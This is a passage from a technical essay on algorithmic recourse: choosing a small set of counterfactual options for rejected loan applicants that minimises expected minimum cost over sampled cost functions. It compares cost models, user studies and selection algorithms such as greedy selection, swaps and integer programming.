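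Nguyen and colleagues measure diversity by direction from the applicant's record, so an option gains nothing by being further away in the same direction, and E loses its advantage from distance. But if A, B, C and E change entirely separate features, their directions are all at right angles, so every pair is equally diverse and E is as good a partner for A as B is by this measure. *DCFO* has the same limitation. It divides the data into regions of similar records and takes at most one option from each, but options from different regions can still be hard for the same people.

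### Filtering by a Pareto front

Another approach collects many candidates and discards any that is dominated, meaning that another candidate is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form the Pareto front.

In *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024) run several existing methods on the same applicant, pool the results, remove invalid and non-actionable options, and keep the Pareto front. In their experiments, this last step removed about 80% of the remaining candidates. They then choose the single option closest to an imaginary ideal with the best available value on every criterion. Stefanowski (2026) restates this approach in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* and suggests letting the user look through the whole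 front if it is small, and otherwise offering the single compromise. *P2CE* (De Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) searches for Pareto-optimal options directly, uses an outlier detector to keep them realistic, and offers the user a range of trade-offs.

Whether the filter is safe depends on the criteria. Suppose the lender treats each of the six cost functions as a criterion. D dominates E because it has a lower cost for all six applicants, so the lender can drop E without losing anything. A, B, C and D all stay, since each has a lower cost than any given rival for at least one applicant. The lender still has to choose a set from these four. If it instead took the single option nearest the ideal, it would pick D, with an EMC of .533, and give up the much lower .217 that A, B and C reach together.

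Stępka and colleagues, however, filter on measures such as distance from the current record and closeness to real data, not on costs. If C were slightly further from the record than A and slightly less typical, A would dominate it and the filter would discard C. Applicants 5 and 6 would then lose their easiest option, and the lowest EMC that three options could reach would rise from .217 to .300. A lender that filters on such measures should therefore be cautious and keep options that might be much easier for some applicants.

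### When variety emerges by itself

A good set often contains varied options, but the lender doesn't need to reward diversity separately to get them. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, using a model of someone choosing a film. The viewer wants a romance with probability .7 and an action film with probability .3. A film of the wrong kind is worth nothing to her, and one of the right kind has a random value that averages 1.

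If the system counts the value of every film on a list of ten, each romance adds .7 and each action film adds .3, so the best list has ten romances. But she will watch only one film tonight. If the system counts only the best film on the list, further romances soon stop adding much, because she probably has a good one already. Under the distribution that Peng and colleagues use in this example, an exponential one, the expected value of the best film is approximately

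.7 log(number of romances) + .3 log(number of action films)

up to a constant. This is highest when the list has seven romances and three action films. An exact calculation gives that list an expected value of 2.37, against 2.05 for ten romances. The variety comes entirely from counting only the film she watches.

The best amount of variety depends on how good an exceptional item can be. If values have an upper limit and are spread evenly below it, the ideal share of romances on a long list falls to about 60%. If extremely good films turn up often enough, one more romance is always worth trying, and the share can rise well above 70%. Recourse looks more like the first case, because no option can cost less than zero. A person also tends to find options of the same kind all easy or all hard, so a second version of A adds even less than a second romance does.

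The EMC likewise counts only the option the applicant takes. Minimising it therefore selects A, B and C without being told to vary the features, and never selects E just for being unusual. If everyone found A easiest, adding other options would not improve the EMC, but a diversity reward would still favour options far from A.

This variety is only as good as the cost distribution it is based on. If the lender wrongly believed that everyone with this record resembled applicants 1 and 2, it would calculate an EMC of .15 for A alone and find that no second option lowered it. A near-copy of A would then look as good as B, even though applicants 3 and 4 need B. For some protection against such errors, the lender can use feature diversity as a tie-breaker and choose, among sets with nearly the same EMC, the one whose options require the most clearly different actions.

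## Describing the costs that users might have

So far, the lender's cost distribution has been a table of six invented applicants. In practice, the lender needs a procedure that produces plausible cost functions for any record, usually hundreds of them. In 2021, Yadav and colleagues published a sampler that does this using only the record and general population statistics. Its steps are simple, but they exclude the cost functions of some ordinary people.

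### The 2021 sampler, step by step

Each run of the sampler invents one user:

1. It picks a random subset of the features that people can change. These are the user's editable features, and she refuses to change any others.
2. It draws a preference score p for each editable feature from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to 1. Here, every way of dividing the total is equally likely. A high score means that the user is willing to change that feature.
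3. It draws a number α between 0 and 1, which sets how far this user thinks of effort in steps and how far in percentiles.
4. For each editable feature, it works out two base costs for every possible change. The step cost is the number of steps the change takes, as a share of all the steps left in that direction. The percentile cost is the share of the population that the change would carry the user past. Features with no natural order, such as type of job, get random base costs instead.
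5. It mixes the two base costs and multiplies the result by 1 − p.
6. It draws the final cost from a Beta distribution, which only gives values between 0 and 1, with the result of step 5 as its mean and a standard deviation of .01.

Before the noise, the cost of changing one feature is therefore

cost = (1 − p) × [α × step cost + (1 − α) × percentile cost]

Suppose the lender's form has five levels of education above our applicant's, and option C would take her up two levels, past 20% of the population. The step cost is 2/5, or .4, and the percentile cost is .2. A simulated user with an α of .5 weighs the two equally, for a combined cost of .3. If her preference score for education is .5, the cost halves to .15, and the noise will usually leave it between .13 and .17. With a preference score of .1, the cost before noise would be .27. If education isn't one of her editable features, the cost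 is infinite.

Yadav and colleagues describe two of their simulated users in full. One is a 45-year-old woman with four editable features and scores of .537 for education, .240 for capital losses, .142 for working hours and .078 for capital gains. For her, moving up three levels of education has a cost of .187, and going from 32 to 70 working hours a week has a cost of .695.

Her lowest-cost option, at .071, is to raise her capital losses from 0 to 1. The same is true for the other user, a man of 24, at .009. In the census data this feature records investment losses, so taken literally, the best option for both is to lose money. The sampler allows this because it picks editable features at random from those that can change, regardless of whether anyone would want to change them. A lender should review its features by hand before using such a sampler.

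### People the sampler cannot produce

Yadav and colleagues argue that the distribution should include almost all plausible cost functions, because the difficulty of changing each feature can range from trivial to maximal relative to the others. But the EMC also depends on absolute costs, and requiring the scores to add up to 1 severely restricts those absolute costs.

With k editable features, the average score is 1/k, so the average multiplier is 1 − 1/k. That is .9 for a user with ten editable features, .5 with two, and 0 with one. So the fewer things a simulated user is willing to change, the easier she finds each of them. The opposite seems at least as likely, since someone with few ways to improve her record may well find all of them hard.

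In the extreme case, a user has only one editable feature. Her only score has to be 1, so every change to an ordered feature has a mean cost of 0. If she can change only her working hours, going from part-time work to 70 hours a week has practically no cost. The printed pseudo-code has no exception for this case. A Beta distribution can't have a mean of exactly 0, so the software must handle the case somehow, but a simple fix such as a tiny positive mean would still leave the cost near 0.

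How often a simulated user has only one editable feature depends on how the sampler picks the subset, which the pseudo-code does not specify. The Florida criminal-justice data has seven features, and Yadav and colleagues fix race and sex, which leaves five. If all 31 non-empty subsets of those five were equally likely, about 16% of simulated users would have a single editable feature. On the census data, with ten features left, the figure would be about 1%.

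Users with two editable features are odd in a different way, because their two multipliers add up to 1, so if one change is hard, the other has to be easy. The earlier example, in which working more hours costs w and paying down debt costs 1 − w, describes such users if both changes have a base cost of 1. In that example, adding the second option halved the EMC from .5 to .25.

Now suppose the two options are longer hours and an evening course, and the applicants differ mainly in how much free time they have. Half have plenty and find either option easy, at .2. The other half have none and find either one hard, at .8. Each option alone has an EMC of .5, and so does the pair, because nobody finds one option easier than the other. The lender would conclude from the sampler that adding the second option halves the expected cost, when it actually leaves the expected cost unchanged.

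This problem shrinks with more editable features but doesn't go away. With k editable features, the scores of any two have a correlation of −1/(k − 1), which is −.33 for four features. A lender could instead represent shared obstacles by drawing two numbers for each simulated user, one for how scarce her time is and one for how scarce her money is, and using them to calculate each option's cost from the time and money it takes. The lender would then have to estimate how many hours and how much money each option takes, which is probably easier than estimating preferences.

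The sampler also makes it hard to interpret the share of users that Yadav and colleagues count as satisfied, meaning those whose minimum cost is below 1. Changing a single editable feature always costs less than 1, however large the change, so the 45-year-old above would count as satisfied even if her only option were a 70-hour week. Ignoring noise, an option that changes several features can reach 1 only if the user has at least three editable features. The measure therefore mostly tests whether an option avoids the features that the user refuses to change. On the Florida data, the main method gave 82.23% of users a usable option and satisfied the same share.

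The base costs produce two smaller artefacts. First, the step cost is a share of the steps that remain, so the last step on a scale always has a step cost of 1. Moving from a master's degree to a doctorate therefore has the same step cost as moving from high school to a doctorate, though the percentile cost partly corrects this. Second, a simulated user either rules out any change to her income or accepts a rise of any size at a finite cost, whereas a real applicant might manage a 10% rise but find 50% impossible.

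### Weights and groups of people

A more common way to describe costs is to multiply the size of the change in each feature by a weight and add up the results. The cost distribution is then a distribution over weights. De Toni et al. use a mixture of six equally likely Gaussians (bell curves) to represent groups in the population as well as differences between individuals within a group.

This can describe the people that the 2021 sampler leaves out. One group could have high weights on both working hours and education because its members are short of time, and another could have high weights on everything that costs money. The table of six applicants is a crude version of the same idea, with no variation within a group. The lender has to decide what the groups are and how common each one is, although De Toni et al. note that the lender could fit the distribution to survey data or expert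 judgements where these exist.

Weights have drawbacks too. A Gaussian has no lower limit, so it can produce negative weights, which would treat effort as a benefit, and the lender has to discard or redraw them. A finite weight also can't represent a user's outright refusal to change a feature. The simplest solution is to keep the first step of the 2021 sampler, in which each user rules out some features, and replace the scores with weights drawn from a mixture.

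### Costs that depend on other features

In both approaches so far, the cost of an option is the sum of separate costs for each feature. De Toni et al. relax this by letting the cost of changing one feature depend on the current values of others:

cost of changing feature k = wₖ × (size of the change) + Σⱼ wⱼₖ × (current value of feature j)

The sum covers the features that affect how hard k is to change. In the paper's example, two features both start at 1 and have to reach 2, with w₁ = 1, w₂ = .5 and a link of 1 from the first to the second. Changing the first feature costs 1. Changing the second then costs .5 + 2, for a total of 3.5. In the other order, the second costs .5 + 1 and the first costs 1, for a total of 2.5.

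The advice therefore includes the order of the steps. In this example the first change makes the second harder, but with a negative link it would make the second easier, as when our applicant finishes her qualification before asking for a better-paid job. Oddly, the link term doesn't depend on the size of the change, so it is the same for a raise of $10 as for a raise of $10,000.

Someone also has to specify the links. De Toni et al. drew theirs by hand for each dataset, then tested what happens when some are wrong. After ten questions to each simulated user, a corruption level of .15 raised the average cost from about 147 to 165 on census data and lowered it from 100 to 98 on credit data. Both differences are small next to the reported spread, so modest errors in the links may not matter much once the user has answered some questions. This may not hold for a lender that sends out a set without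 asking anything, because it has no answers to compensate for a bad guess.

### A range of costs without probabilities

The lender could also avoid probabilities altogether and list only which cost functions it considers possible. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation*, define cost through a matrix A:

cost(x, x′) = (x′ − x)ᵀ A (x′ − x)

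For two features that change by d₁ and d₂, this cost is a₁d₁² + a₂d₂² + 2b d₁d₂. The last term lets the changes interact. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are both .6 and each feature has to change by 1. Either change alone costs .6. With b at .3, both together cost 1.8, more than the sum of 1.2, which fits a user who doesn't have enough evenings for both extra hours and a course. With b at −.3, both together cost only .6, because most of the work for one change also counts toward the other.

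Squaring assumes that a change twice as large costs four times as much. It also assumes that moving down costs the same as moving up, so the lender needs separate rules to stop the method from treating the loss of a qualification as an option.

Nguyen and colleagues start with every matrix of this kind, scaled so that no option costs more than its squared distance from the current record. The user's answers to questions rule out some matrices, and the method recommends an option whose worst-case cost is low under the rest. Before the first answer, an option's worst-case cost is its squared distance, so everybody with the same record gets the nearest option.

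At that stage, adding options to the nearest one doesn't help if the lender judges sets by their worst-case cost. One of the possible users finds every option as hard as the scaling allows, and her lowest-cost option in any set is the nearest one. She is like the seventh applicant in the earlier example, for whom every option cost .95. This approach makes sense for a lender that will ask questions, but a lender that won't ask them needs either probabilities or a measure such as worst-case regret.

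### Learning costs from comparisons

All these methods still need numbers from somewhere. The pairwise questions in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* avoid asking people how many times harder one change is than another. The method converts the answers into costs with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each feature f a strength βf:

P(f is easier to change than g) = exp(βf) / (exp(βf) + exp(βg))

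The cost of changing feature f is −βf. To compare two options, the method pairs each feature from one with each feature from the other and averages the probabilities over all pairs.

A ranking of the features is not enough to calculate how likely one option is to be easier than another. In the paper's example, one option changes the loan amount and the applicant's age, and the other changes her address and income. If exp(β) is 10 for the amount, 3 for the address, 2 for income and 1 for age, the first option has a 55% chance of being easier. If the values for address and income are 9 and 8 instead, the features stay in the same order, but the chance falls to 32%.

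Adding the same constant to every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons can't determine the constant. If a lender adds up costs across features, the choice of constant can determine whether A, which changes one feature, has a lower total cost than D, which changes three. Averaging over pairs avoids this problem, but it treats three changes as no harder than one if all are equally easy. The model also gives each feature a single cost, whatever the size of the change.

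In simulations with 5 to 20 features, the method recovered the strengths well when it had enough comparisons, including comparisons between whole options. But the simulated answers came from the same Bradley–Terry model that the method fitted, so the simulations show that the calculation works, but not that people's answers follow this model.

### What is known about real people's costs

The most basic assumption in most of these models is that larger changes are harder. *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) tested this with 362 participants and, according to Choudhury and colleagues, found no correlation between an option's closeness to the current record and people's willingness to accept it. Step costs and percentile costs are both distances, so this result is also a problem for the 2021 sampler, although its preference scores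 may capture some of what plain distance misses.

The two-day study by Choudhury and colleagues gives the most detailed evidence on individuals. They recruited 43 people, largely through a US university's student mailing lists and personal contacts, and 41 finished. In the first interview, which lasted about an hour, each participant imagined being the applicant in 25 rejected loan applications and chose between two options for each. They fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices and multiplied the resulting weights by the size of each change, which the original method does not do.

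A second interview tested the weights on 15 new applications, each with one option that was better by the participant's own weights and another that was closer by plain distance. Participants chose the option favored by their own weights 80.2% of the time on average. Of the 41 participants, 31 chose it at least 70% of the time, and only two preferred the closer option in most cases. This is good evidence that people differ in stable ways, at least over two interviews, and that a weight for each feature captures much of the difference.

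The interviewer used nine further applications to look for limits, taking the option that a participant preferred and making its change larger, step by step, until the participant switched to the other option or rejected both. One participant wouldn't accept a credit score target above 780, because going higher would take years of on-time payments. Another considered an income rise of more than 20% unrealistic without a new job. The 2021 sampler has no such limits, but the lender can easily add them by drawing a maximum change for each editable feature and assigning infinite cost to anything beyond it.

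The remaining ten applications tested whether people prefer round numbers. They didn't, and chose the rounded version 50.64% of the time.

Choudhury and colleagues then combined the limits and the weights into the model mentioned earlier, which had 84.37% accuracy. That figure is uncertain because it covers only the 32 cases, out of 369, in which both options were within the participant's limits. The model got 27 of them right, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 68% to 93%, even if we treat those cases as independent. The researchers also designed the model using the same data, as they acknowledge.

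A lender could use a study like this to build a cost distribution. Each participant's weights and limits form one cost function, and the lender treats all the functions as equally likely. Because all participants judge the same applications, the differences between their cost functions approximate how much costs can vary among people with identical records, which is what the lender needs to know. The groups and their sizes come from the sample, so no one has to invent them. But the sample has to resemble the lender's rejected applicants, so a sample made up largely of students is unsuitable.

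Surveys on this scale are expensive, and Kenny and colleagues studied whether language models could supply the answers instead. They proposed four metrics to test whether popular cost functions meet the minimum requirements for a meaningful distance. They also used language models as labellers, with prompts that described what a good measure of cost should do. Methods based on the Bradley–Terry model performed best, but only when language models supplied labels on a larger scale, and Kenny and colleagues recommend using the two together.

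Using a model's answers is a promising way to replace an arbitrary shared cost function with a more sensible one, but it is less clear that they can supply a cost distribution. If the model answers each question once, for a typical applicant, the result is a single cost function, for which one option is always enough. The lender could ask the model to answer as an applicant with medical bills, then as one with no free time, and so on. Those answers might well be realistic, but the lender would still have to know how common each kind of applicant is.

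### Tests with the wrong distribution

Any cost distribution will be partly wrong, so it matters how much the errors affect the results. There was little loss in the two 2021 tests mentioned earlier, in which the test users' costs differed from those used in the search. In *INSPIRE*, Yadav and colleagues still describe the method as robust to a misspecified distribution.

In the first test, Yadav and colleagues fixed α at values from 0 to 1, in increments of .2, separately for the cost functions used in the search and for the test users. At the extremes, the search used costs based only on percentiles while the users' costs were based only on steps, or the reverse. Even then, satisfaction hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to the preference scores, which vary so much that they matter more than the base costs.

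A less favorable explanation is that the measure could hardly have detected a mistake about base costs. Changing α doesn't affect which features a user refuses to change, and it can't raise the cost of changing a single feature to 1. In the main experiment on the census data, 76.07% of users had a usable option and 72.57% were satisfied, so the size of a finite cost made the difference for only 3.5% of them. Average minimum cost, or coverage at a lower threshold such as .2, would have been a more sensitive test.

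The second test varied which features users were willing to edit. Yadav and colleagues generated 500 subsets of editable features for the test users and measured how far each was from the nearest subset in the search's own sample. Satisfaction fell by about three percentage points as the distance grew, then levelled off.

The shift was probably small, however. Ten changeable features have 1,024 possible subsets. If all were equally likely, the search's usual 1,000 samples would include about 62% of them, and almost every other subset would differ from a sampled one by a single feature. The test does show that the method can handle users who don't exactly match any it sampled, but not what happens if most real applicants share a few combinations that the sampler rarely produces.

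More importantly, both tests used only cost functions from the sampler's own family. The test users' costs still added up across features, their scores added up to 1, and they either refused a feature altogether or accepted any change to it. None was short of time in a way that made several options hard at once, and none had a limit like that of the participant who wouldn't aim for a credit score above 780. Robustness within the family is useful to know about, but it is very weak evidence about real applicants.

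Later work has also mostly used simulated users. Nguyen and colleagues gave theirs ten randomly generated cost matrices. Kancheti (2025) used simulated preferences on three benchmark datasets for *HARE*, a method that collects feedback on whole options.

A lender can run a harder test without recruiting anyone by searching for a set with one family of cost functions and scoring it with a very different one. For instance, it could find a set with the 2021 sampler and score it with costs based on scarce time and money. In the example with longer hours and an evening course, this would show that the second option adds nothing, and the lender could look for one that requires money instead of time.

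## Finding the set

Once the lender can sample cost functions, it can estimate the EMC of any set of options, but it still has to find a good set. The easiest approach is to separate the search for options from the choice between them:

1. Generate a pool of altered records that change only what the applicant can change.
2. Run the model on each one and discard those it refuses.
3. Discard any option that nobody would prefer to another one in the pool.
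4. Sample M cost functions and work out what each remaining option costs under each of them. This gives a matrix with a row for every option and a column for every cost function.
5. Choose the k rows with the lowest EMC.

The table of six applicants is a small matrix of this kind, with four rows and six columns. A real matrix might have 500 rows and 1,000 columns. That is only half a million numbers, and comparing sets doesn't require running the model again. The difficulty is the number of sets. With 500 options there are about 21 million sets of three, which a computer can check one by one, but about 255 billion sets of five.

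### Filling the pool

The pool limits how low the EMC can go, so it should contain many kinds of option. Feature diversity is useful for building the pool, because a useless option there wastes only one run of the model, whereas in the letter it would take up a place.

If the form has few features and each has few possible values, the lender can list every combination of changes. Otherwise it can run several existing methods and pool the results, as Stępka and colleagues do, or make small changes to the good options it already has. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) describes a newer way to generate candidates, a search that uses a language model within a fixed budget. The search scores the final set on the number of options, their average proximity and sparsity, and the average distance from each option to its nearest neighbour. None of these measures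 a user's minimum cost, so a lender could use the search to fill the pool but should still choose the set by EMC.

### Removing dominated options

If A requires ten more hours a week, nobody needs another valid option that requires ten more hours and a short course. More generally, the lender can drop an option if another valid option changes every feature in the same direction by the same amount or less. For a feature with no natural order, such as type of job, the other option has to make the same change or none.

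The lender can safely replace an option with one that requires no larger change to any feature, if every plausible cost function rises with the size of each change. The smaller option then costs no more on any feature, so its total cost is no higher for anyone and the replacement can't raise anybody's minimum cost. The lender can apply this rule before sampling any cost functions.

The assumption fails when one change makes another easier. Under the matrix costs of Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, two changes can have a lower cost together than either has alone, so an option that makes both should stay. The 2021 sampler also violates the assumption, because its random noise can give a larger change a slightly lower cost than a smaller one, but relying on the assumption there does little harm.

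A more practical worry is that an option that only just passes today may fail after the lender retrains its model, while a larger change would still pass. A lender that wants a safety margin should build it into step 2, for instance by requiring a higher predicted probability of approval, because step 3 will otherwise throw out the safer options.

Once the matrix exists, the lender can also drop any row whose costs are at least as high as some other row's in every column. This removes options that the first rule misses, such as E, which D dominates on cost even though the two change different features. With few columns, though, a row may look dominated only because the sample includes nobody it suits.

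### Greedy selection

The lender can start with the best single option and keep adding whichever one lowers the EMC most. To choose five options from a pool of 500, this greedy method calculates the EMC at most 2,500 times.

The greedy method is much safer than taking the options with the best individual averages, as an example in *Hitting the High Notes* shows. A manager picks a team of ten, and only the team's best score counts. Ten candidates always score 1.1, and another ten score 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The first group has better averages, but its best score is always 1.1, while the second group's expected best score is about 6.5. The greedy method would pick one candidate from the first group and nine from the second, which is very slightly better than picking all ten from the second.

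Greedy selection also comes with a guarantee, but one that applies to savings and not to costs:

saving(S) = baseline − EMC(S)

The baseline is the cost of receiving no option, such as the penalty L. It must be at least as high as every cost in the matrix. For the table of six applicants, a baseline of 1 is high enough.

Savings have diminishing returns, a property that mathematicians call submodularity. In the Stanford lecture slides *CS246*, Leskovec and Kanatsoulis (2025) define this to mean that adding an item to a set helps no more than adding it to a smaller set contained in the first. When an applicant's cheapest option so far costs m, a new option that costs c saves her m − c if it is cheaper, and nothing otherwise. If the lender had already added other options, m would be the same or lower, so the new option would save her the same amount or less. This is true under every cost function,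 so it is also true on average, whatever their probabilities.

The guarantee follows in four steps:

1. Call the saving of the best possible set of k options OPT, and suppose the greedy method has saved g so far. Adding the whole best set to its current choices would bring the saving to at least OPT, because extra options never raise the minimum cost.
2. By diminishing returns, the separate gains from adding each of those k options alone must sum to at least OPT − g. At least one of them must therefore gain (OPT − g)/k or more.
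3. The greedy method takes the option with the largest gain, so every step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap.
4. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of OPT.

Viappiani and Boutilier show that, for recommendation sets, the greedy method reaches at least 75% of the best value with two options and at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, with any number.

In the example, the greedy method picks D first, then A (which ties with B), then B, for an EMC of .300. The best three are A, B and C, with an EMC of .217. The greedy set achieves 89% of the best possible saving (.700 out of .783), but its EMC is 38% higher than the best. With three options, the greedy method is guaranteed to achieve at least 70% of the best saving, which would have allowed an EMC as high as .449.

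The guarantee also gets weaker as the baseline rises. With a baseline of 10, the greedy method would pick the same three options, but the guarantee would allow an EMC of 3.1, more than three times the cost of the hardest option in the table. The 63% guarantee therefore gives little assurance to a lender that sets a high penalty for people it can't help.

The greedy method goes wrong here because it never reconsiders its first pick, and the best single option is often a compromise. In a similar example from Viappiani and Boutilier, half the customers for a laptop care only about processor speed and half only about battery life. The greedy method starts with a balanced laptop and reaches an expected value of .8, whereas the two extreme models together reach 1.

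Diminishing returns also provide a cheap check on any set the lender has found:

best EMC with k options ≥ EMC(S) − (the k largest reductions from adding one option to S)

The only option left to add to D, A and B is C, which would lower the EMC by .083, so no set of three can score below .217. The lender can stop searching if this check shows that a set is close to the best possible.

The same property saves time, because an option's gain never increases from one round to the next. The lender can recalculate gains in order of their old values, from largest to smallest, and stop once the best new gain exceeds every old gain not yet recalculated. In the third round of the example, B lowers the EMC by .117. C would have lowered it by only .083 in the previous round, so the lender doesn't need to check C again. Leskovec and Kanatsoulis call this lazy greedy selection.

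### Improving the set with swaps

Replacing D with C turns the greedy set into the best one. To find such swaps quickly, the lender can store two numbers for each cost function: m₁, the cost of the cheapest option in the set, and m₂, the cost of the second cheapest. Suppose it removes one option and adds another that costs c. There are two cases:

- If the removed option was not the cheapest, the old minimum is still available, and the cost falls by max(0, m₁ − c).
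- If the removed option was the cheapest, the user takes either the second cheapest or the new one, and the cost falls by m₁ − min(m₂, c). If this is negative, the cost rises.

The reduction in EMC is the average reduction over all cost functions. When C replaces D in the set of D, A and B, applicants 1 to 4 keep the options they were using. Applicant 5's cost falls from .6 to .2 and applicant 6's from .6 to .5. The total reduction is .5, or .083 per applicant, so the EMC falls from .300 to .217.

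This formula comes from research on k-medoids clustering, which picks k representative items from a dataset so that every item is close to one of them. Schubert and Rousseeuw (2020), in *Fast and Eager k-Medoids Clustering*, show how to calculate the effect of removing each of the k items in a single pass, and *BanditPAM* (2020) writes both cases in one line. Their calculations don't assume the properties of spatial distance, so they work equally well for a matrix of costs.

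Viappiani and Boutilier propose a different local search, called query iteration, which groups the cost functions by their lowest-cost option in the set, replaces each option with the best one for its group, and repeats. Starting from D, A and B, it also finds C, because C is the best option for applicants 5 and 6. But it can get stuck where a swap would still improve the set. If the set is A and D, applicants 3 to 6 all take D. B ties with D at an average of .55 for those four, and no option has a lower average. Query iteration can therefore stop there, with an EMC of .417. Swapping D for B lowers the EMC to .383, because applicants 5 and 6 can then move to A. Schubert and Rousseeuw criticise a similar clustering method because it also requires a replacement to serve the whole existing group.

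Swaps never raise the EMC, so if they start from a greedily selected set, its guarantee still holds. In the loan example, repeated swaps reach the best pair or the best three from any starting set. In larger problems, they can stop at a set that no single swap improves, even though a very different set would be better.

### Cost-Optimized Local Search

Yadav and colleagues' Cost-Optimized Local Search (COLS) combines swapping with the search for candidates. It starts with k altered copies of the applicant's record. In each round, it changes two features of every option in the current set to make new candidates, calculates the benefit of each possible swap between old options and new ones, and makes the swaps that help. It stops after a fixed number of model runs. The paper usually allows 5,000 runs for a set of ten options, which gives about 500 rounds.

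Changing two features at a time lets the search replace one kind of effort with another. To get from A to B, it has to undo the extra hours and reduce the debt. With only one change at a time, it would have to pass through either the original record, which the model rejects, or an option that requires both changes.

The paper's pseudocode for the benefit of a swap has several errors, so anyone implementing COLS should use the two-case formula above instead. The pseudocode has "arg max" where it needs the lowest-cost option, although the comment beside it correctly describes the best and second best. It also includes a swap's gains but omits its losses, which the proof includes. For instance, with A and B in the set, replacing A with C helps applicants 5 and 6 and hurts applicants 1 and 2. Even with "arg max" corrected, the pseudocode would give a reduction of .167 in the EMC, when the swap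 actually raises it from .383 to .433.

The proof itself has a smaller omission. It considers only users whose lowest-cost option is the one the swap removes, so it misses any gains for other users. If the set is C and D, replacing C with A lowers the EMC from .450 to .417, mostly because applicants 1 and 2 switch from D to A, but the proof's test would reject this swap. Any single swap that passes the test does lower the EMC, but the search would miss some improvements.

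Making several swaps at once causes another problem, because the benefit of each swap is calculated with the rest of the set held fixed. Suppose the set contains A and a near-copy of A, and the new candidates are B and a near-copy of B. Replacing one version of A with a version of B lowers the EMC from .617 to .383. Replacing both leaves the applicant with two versions of B and raises the EMC to .650. COLS as printed chooses all its swaps from a single table of benefits, so it needs to recalculate the table after each swap.

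*Faster k-Medoids Clustering* (2018), an earlier version of Schubert and Rousseeuw's work, allowed several swaps per round. The later version makes each useful swap as soon as it finds one and updates the stored costs before looking for the next, so it evaluates each swap against current costs.

The errors may be only in the paper, since the software performed well. COLS, the better search in the comparison described earlier, raised the share of satisfied users from 49.8% to 68.8% and cut the average cost for users with a usable option from .597 to .391. The plain search changes its set only when an entire new set has a lower EMC, whereas COLS can keep one good candidate from a new set and discard the other nine.

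This 19-point difference comes from the search method, not the objective. Yadav and colleagues did not try COLS on the rival objectives, arguing that swaps take a lot of computation to evaluate for diversity. But proximity and sparsity are averages over individual options, so swaps are as easy to evaluate for them as for the EMC.

To reduce the risk of getting stuck, Yadav and colleagues also split the budget between several runs of COLS with different starting sets and keep the best result. They call this Parallel Cost-Optimized Local Search (P-COLS). On two datasets, each in two versions, it raised the share of satisfied users by 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points in three cases and lowered it by 2.6 points in the fourth, so using several starts seems to help a little on balance.

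A large budget may not be necessary. In a test with 100 users, both versions satisfied about 70% of them with 500 model runs and began to level off at around 1,000. COLS discards candidates that don't improve the current set, even though they might be useful later. The lender can instead keep every valid candidate COLS generates, then apply greedy selection and swaps to the whole collection at the end, which requires no extra model runs.

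### Exact solutions

If the lender wants to be certain that it has the best set in the pool, it can use integer programming, which optimises a formula whose variables must be whole numbers. Let yᵢ be 1 if the set includes option i and 0 if not, let zᵢⱼ be 1 if cost function j takes option i, and let cᵢⱼ be the cost in the matrix. The problem is then to

minimise (1/M) Σⱼ Σᵢ cᵢⱼ zᵢⱼ

subject to:

- Σᵢ zᵢⱼ = 1 for every j, so each user takes one option
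- zᵢⱼ ≤ yᵢ, so users can take only options in the set
- Σᵢ yᵢ = k, so the set has k options

For 500 options and 1,000 cost functions, there are 500,000 z variables, but only the 500 y variables have to be whole numbers, because once the set is fixed, the best choice is to give each user her lowest-cost option. A solver typically uses branch and bound. It tries including or excluding particular options, calculates a lower limit on the EMC for each branch, and drops the branches that can't beat the best set so far. If it runs out of time, it still returns its best set and how much better, at most, any other set could be.

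The other advantage of integer programming is that the lender can easily add requirements. For example, among the pairs in which no applicant's minimum cost exceeds .6, D with either A or B has the best EMC, .417. The lender could also require at least one option that costs no money, or limit the number that involve studying.

The time a solver needs is hard to predict. Schubert and Rousseeuw mention that in 1985 a researcher used a Cray-1S supercomputer to solve problems of this kind with up to 900 items. Computers and solvers have improved greatly since, but the problem is NP-hard, so some large cases may still take too long. When choosing three options from a few hundred, it is simpler to check every set. For larger sets, greedy selection followed by swaps is a sensible default, and the lower limit from diminishing returns can serve as a check.

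### Why guarantees from k-median do not apply

The integer program above is a form of the k-median problem, in which a planner chooses k sites to minimize customers' average distance to their nearest site. Here the options are the sites and the cost functions are the customers. For k-median with real distances, some methods guarantee an average within a fixed factor of the best possible. *OneBatchPAM* (De Mathelin, Cecchi and colleagues, 2025) cites a factor of 5 for repeatedly swapping one site at a time, and just over 3 for swapping several at once.

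These factors depend on the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Recourse costs need not follow it. For example, one applicant could plausibly find both extra hours and an evening course easy, at .1 each, while another finds the hours easy, at .1, but the course very hard, at .9. If these costs were distances, the second applicant could reach the course by way of the hours and then the first applicant, for a total of .3, so her direct distance to the course couldn't be .9.

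Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an EMC within a fixed factor of the best for arbitrary costs. Suppose that every option costs 0 for the applicants it suits and 1 for everyone else. The EMC is then 0 only if the k options together suit everyone. Deciding whether such a set exists is the set cover problem, which is NP-complete. A method with a fixed-factor guarantee would have to find a set with an EMC of 0 whenever one exists, because any multiple of 0 is 0, and so it would solve set cover.

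The missing guarantee matters little in practice. It would only keep the EMC within five times the best value, and in the loan example that limit is 1.08, which is worse than offering any single option. De Mathelin and colleagues report that swaps often come within 2% of the best result in clustering, far closer than the theoretical bound. Recourse costs may behave differently, but the lender can check by solving a few dozen cases exactly and comparing the results.

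### One set for many people

The columns of the matrix can also represent real people instead of guesses about one person. A lender might want to publish a single list of options for everyone it refuses. Each rejected applicant is then a column, and an option she can't use has infinite cost in her column.

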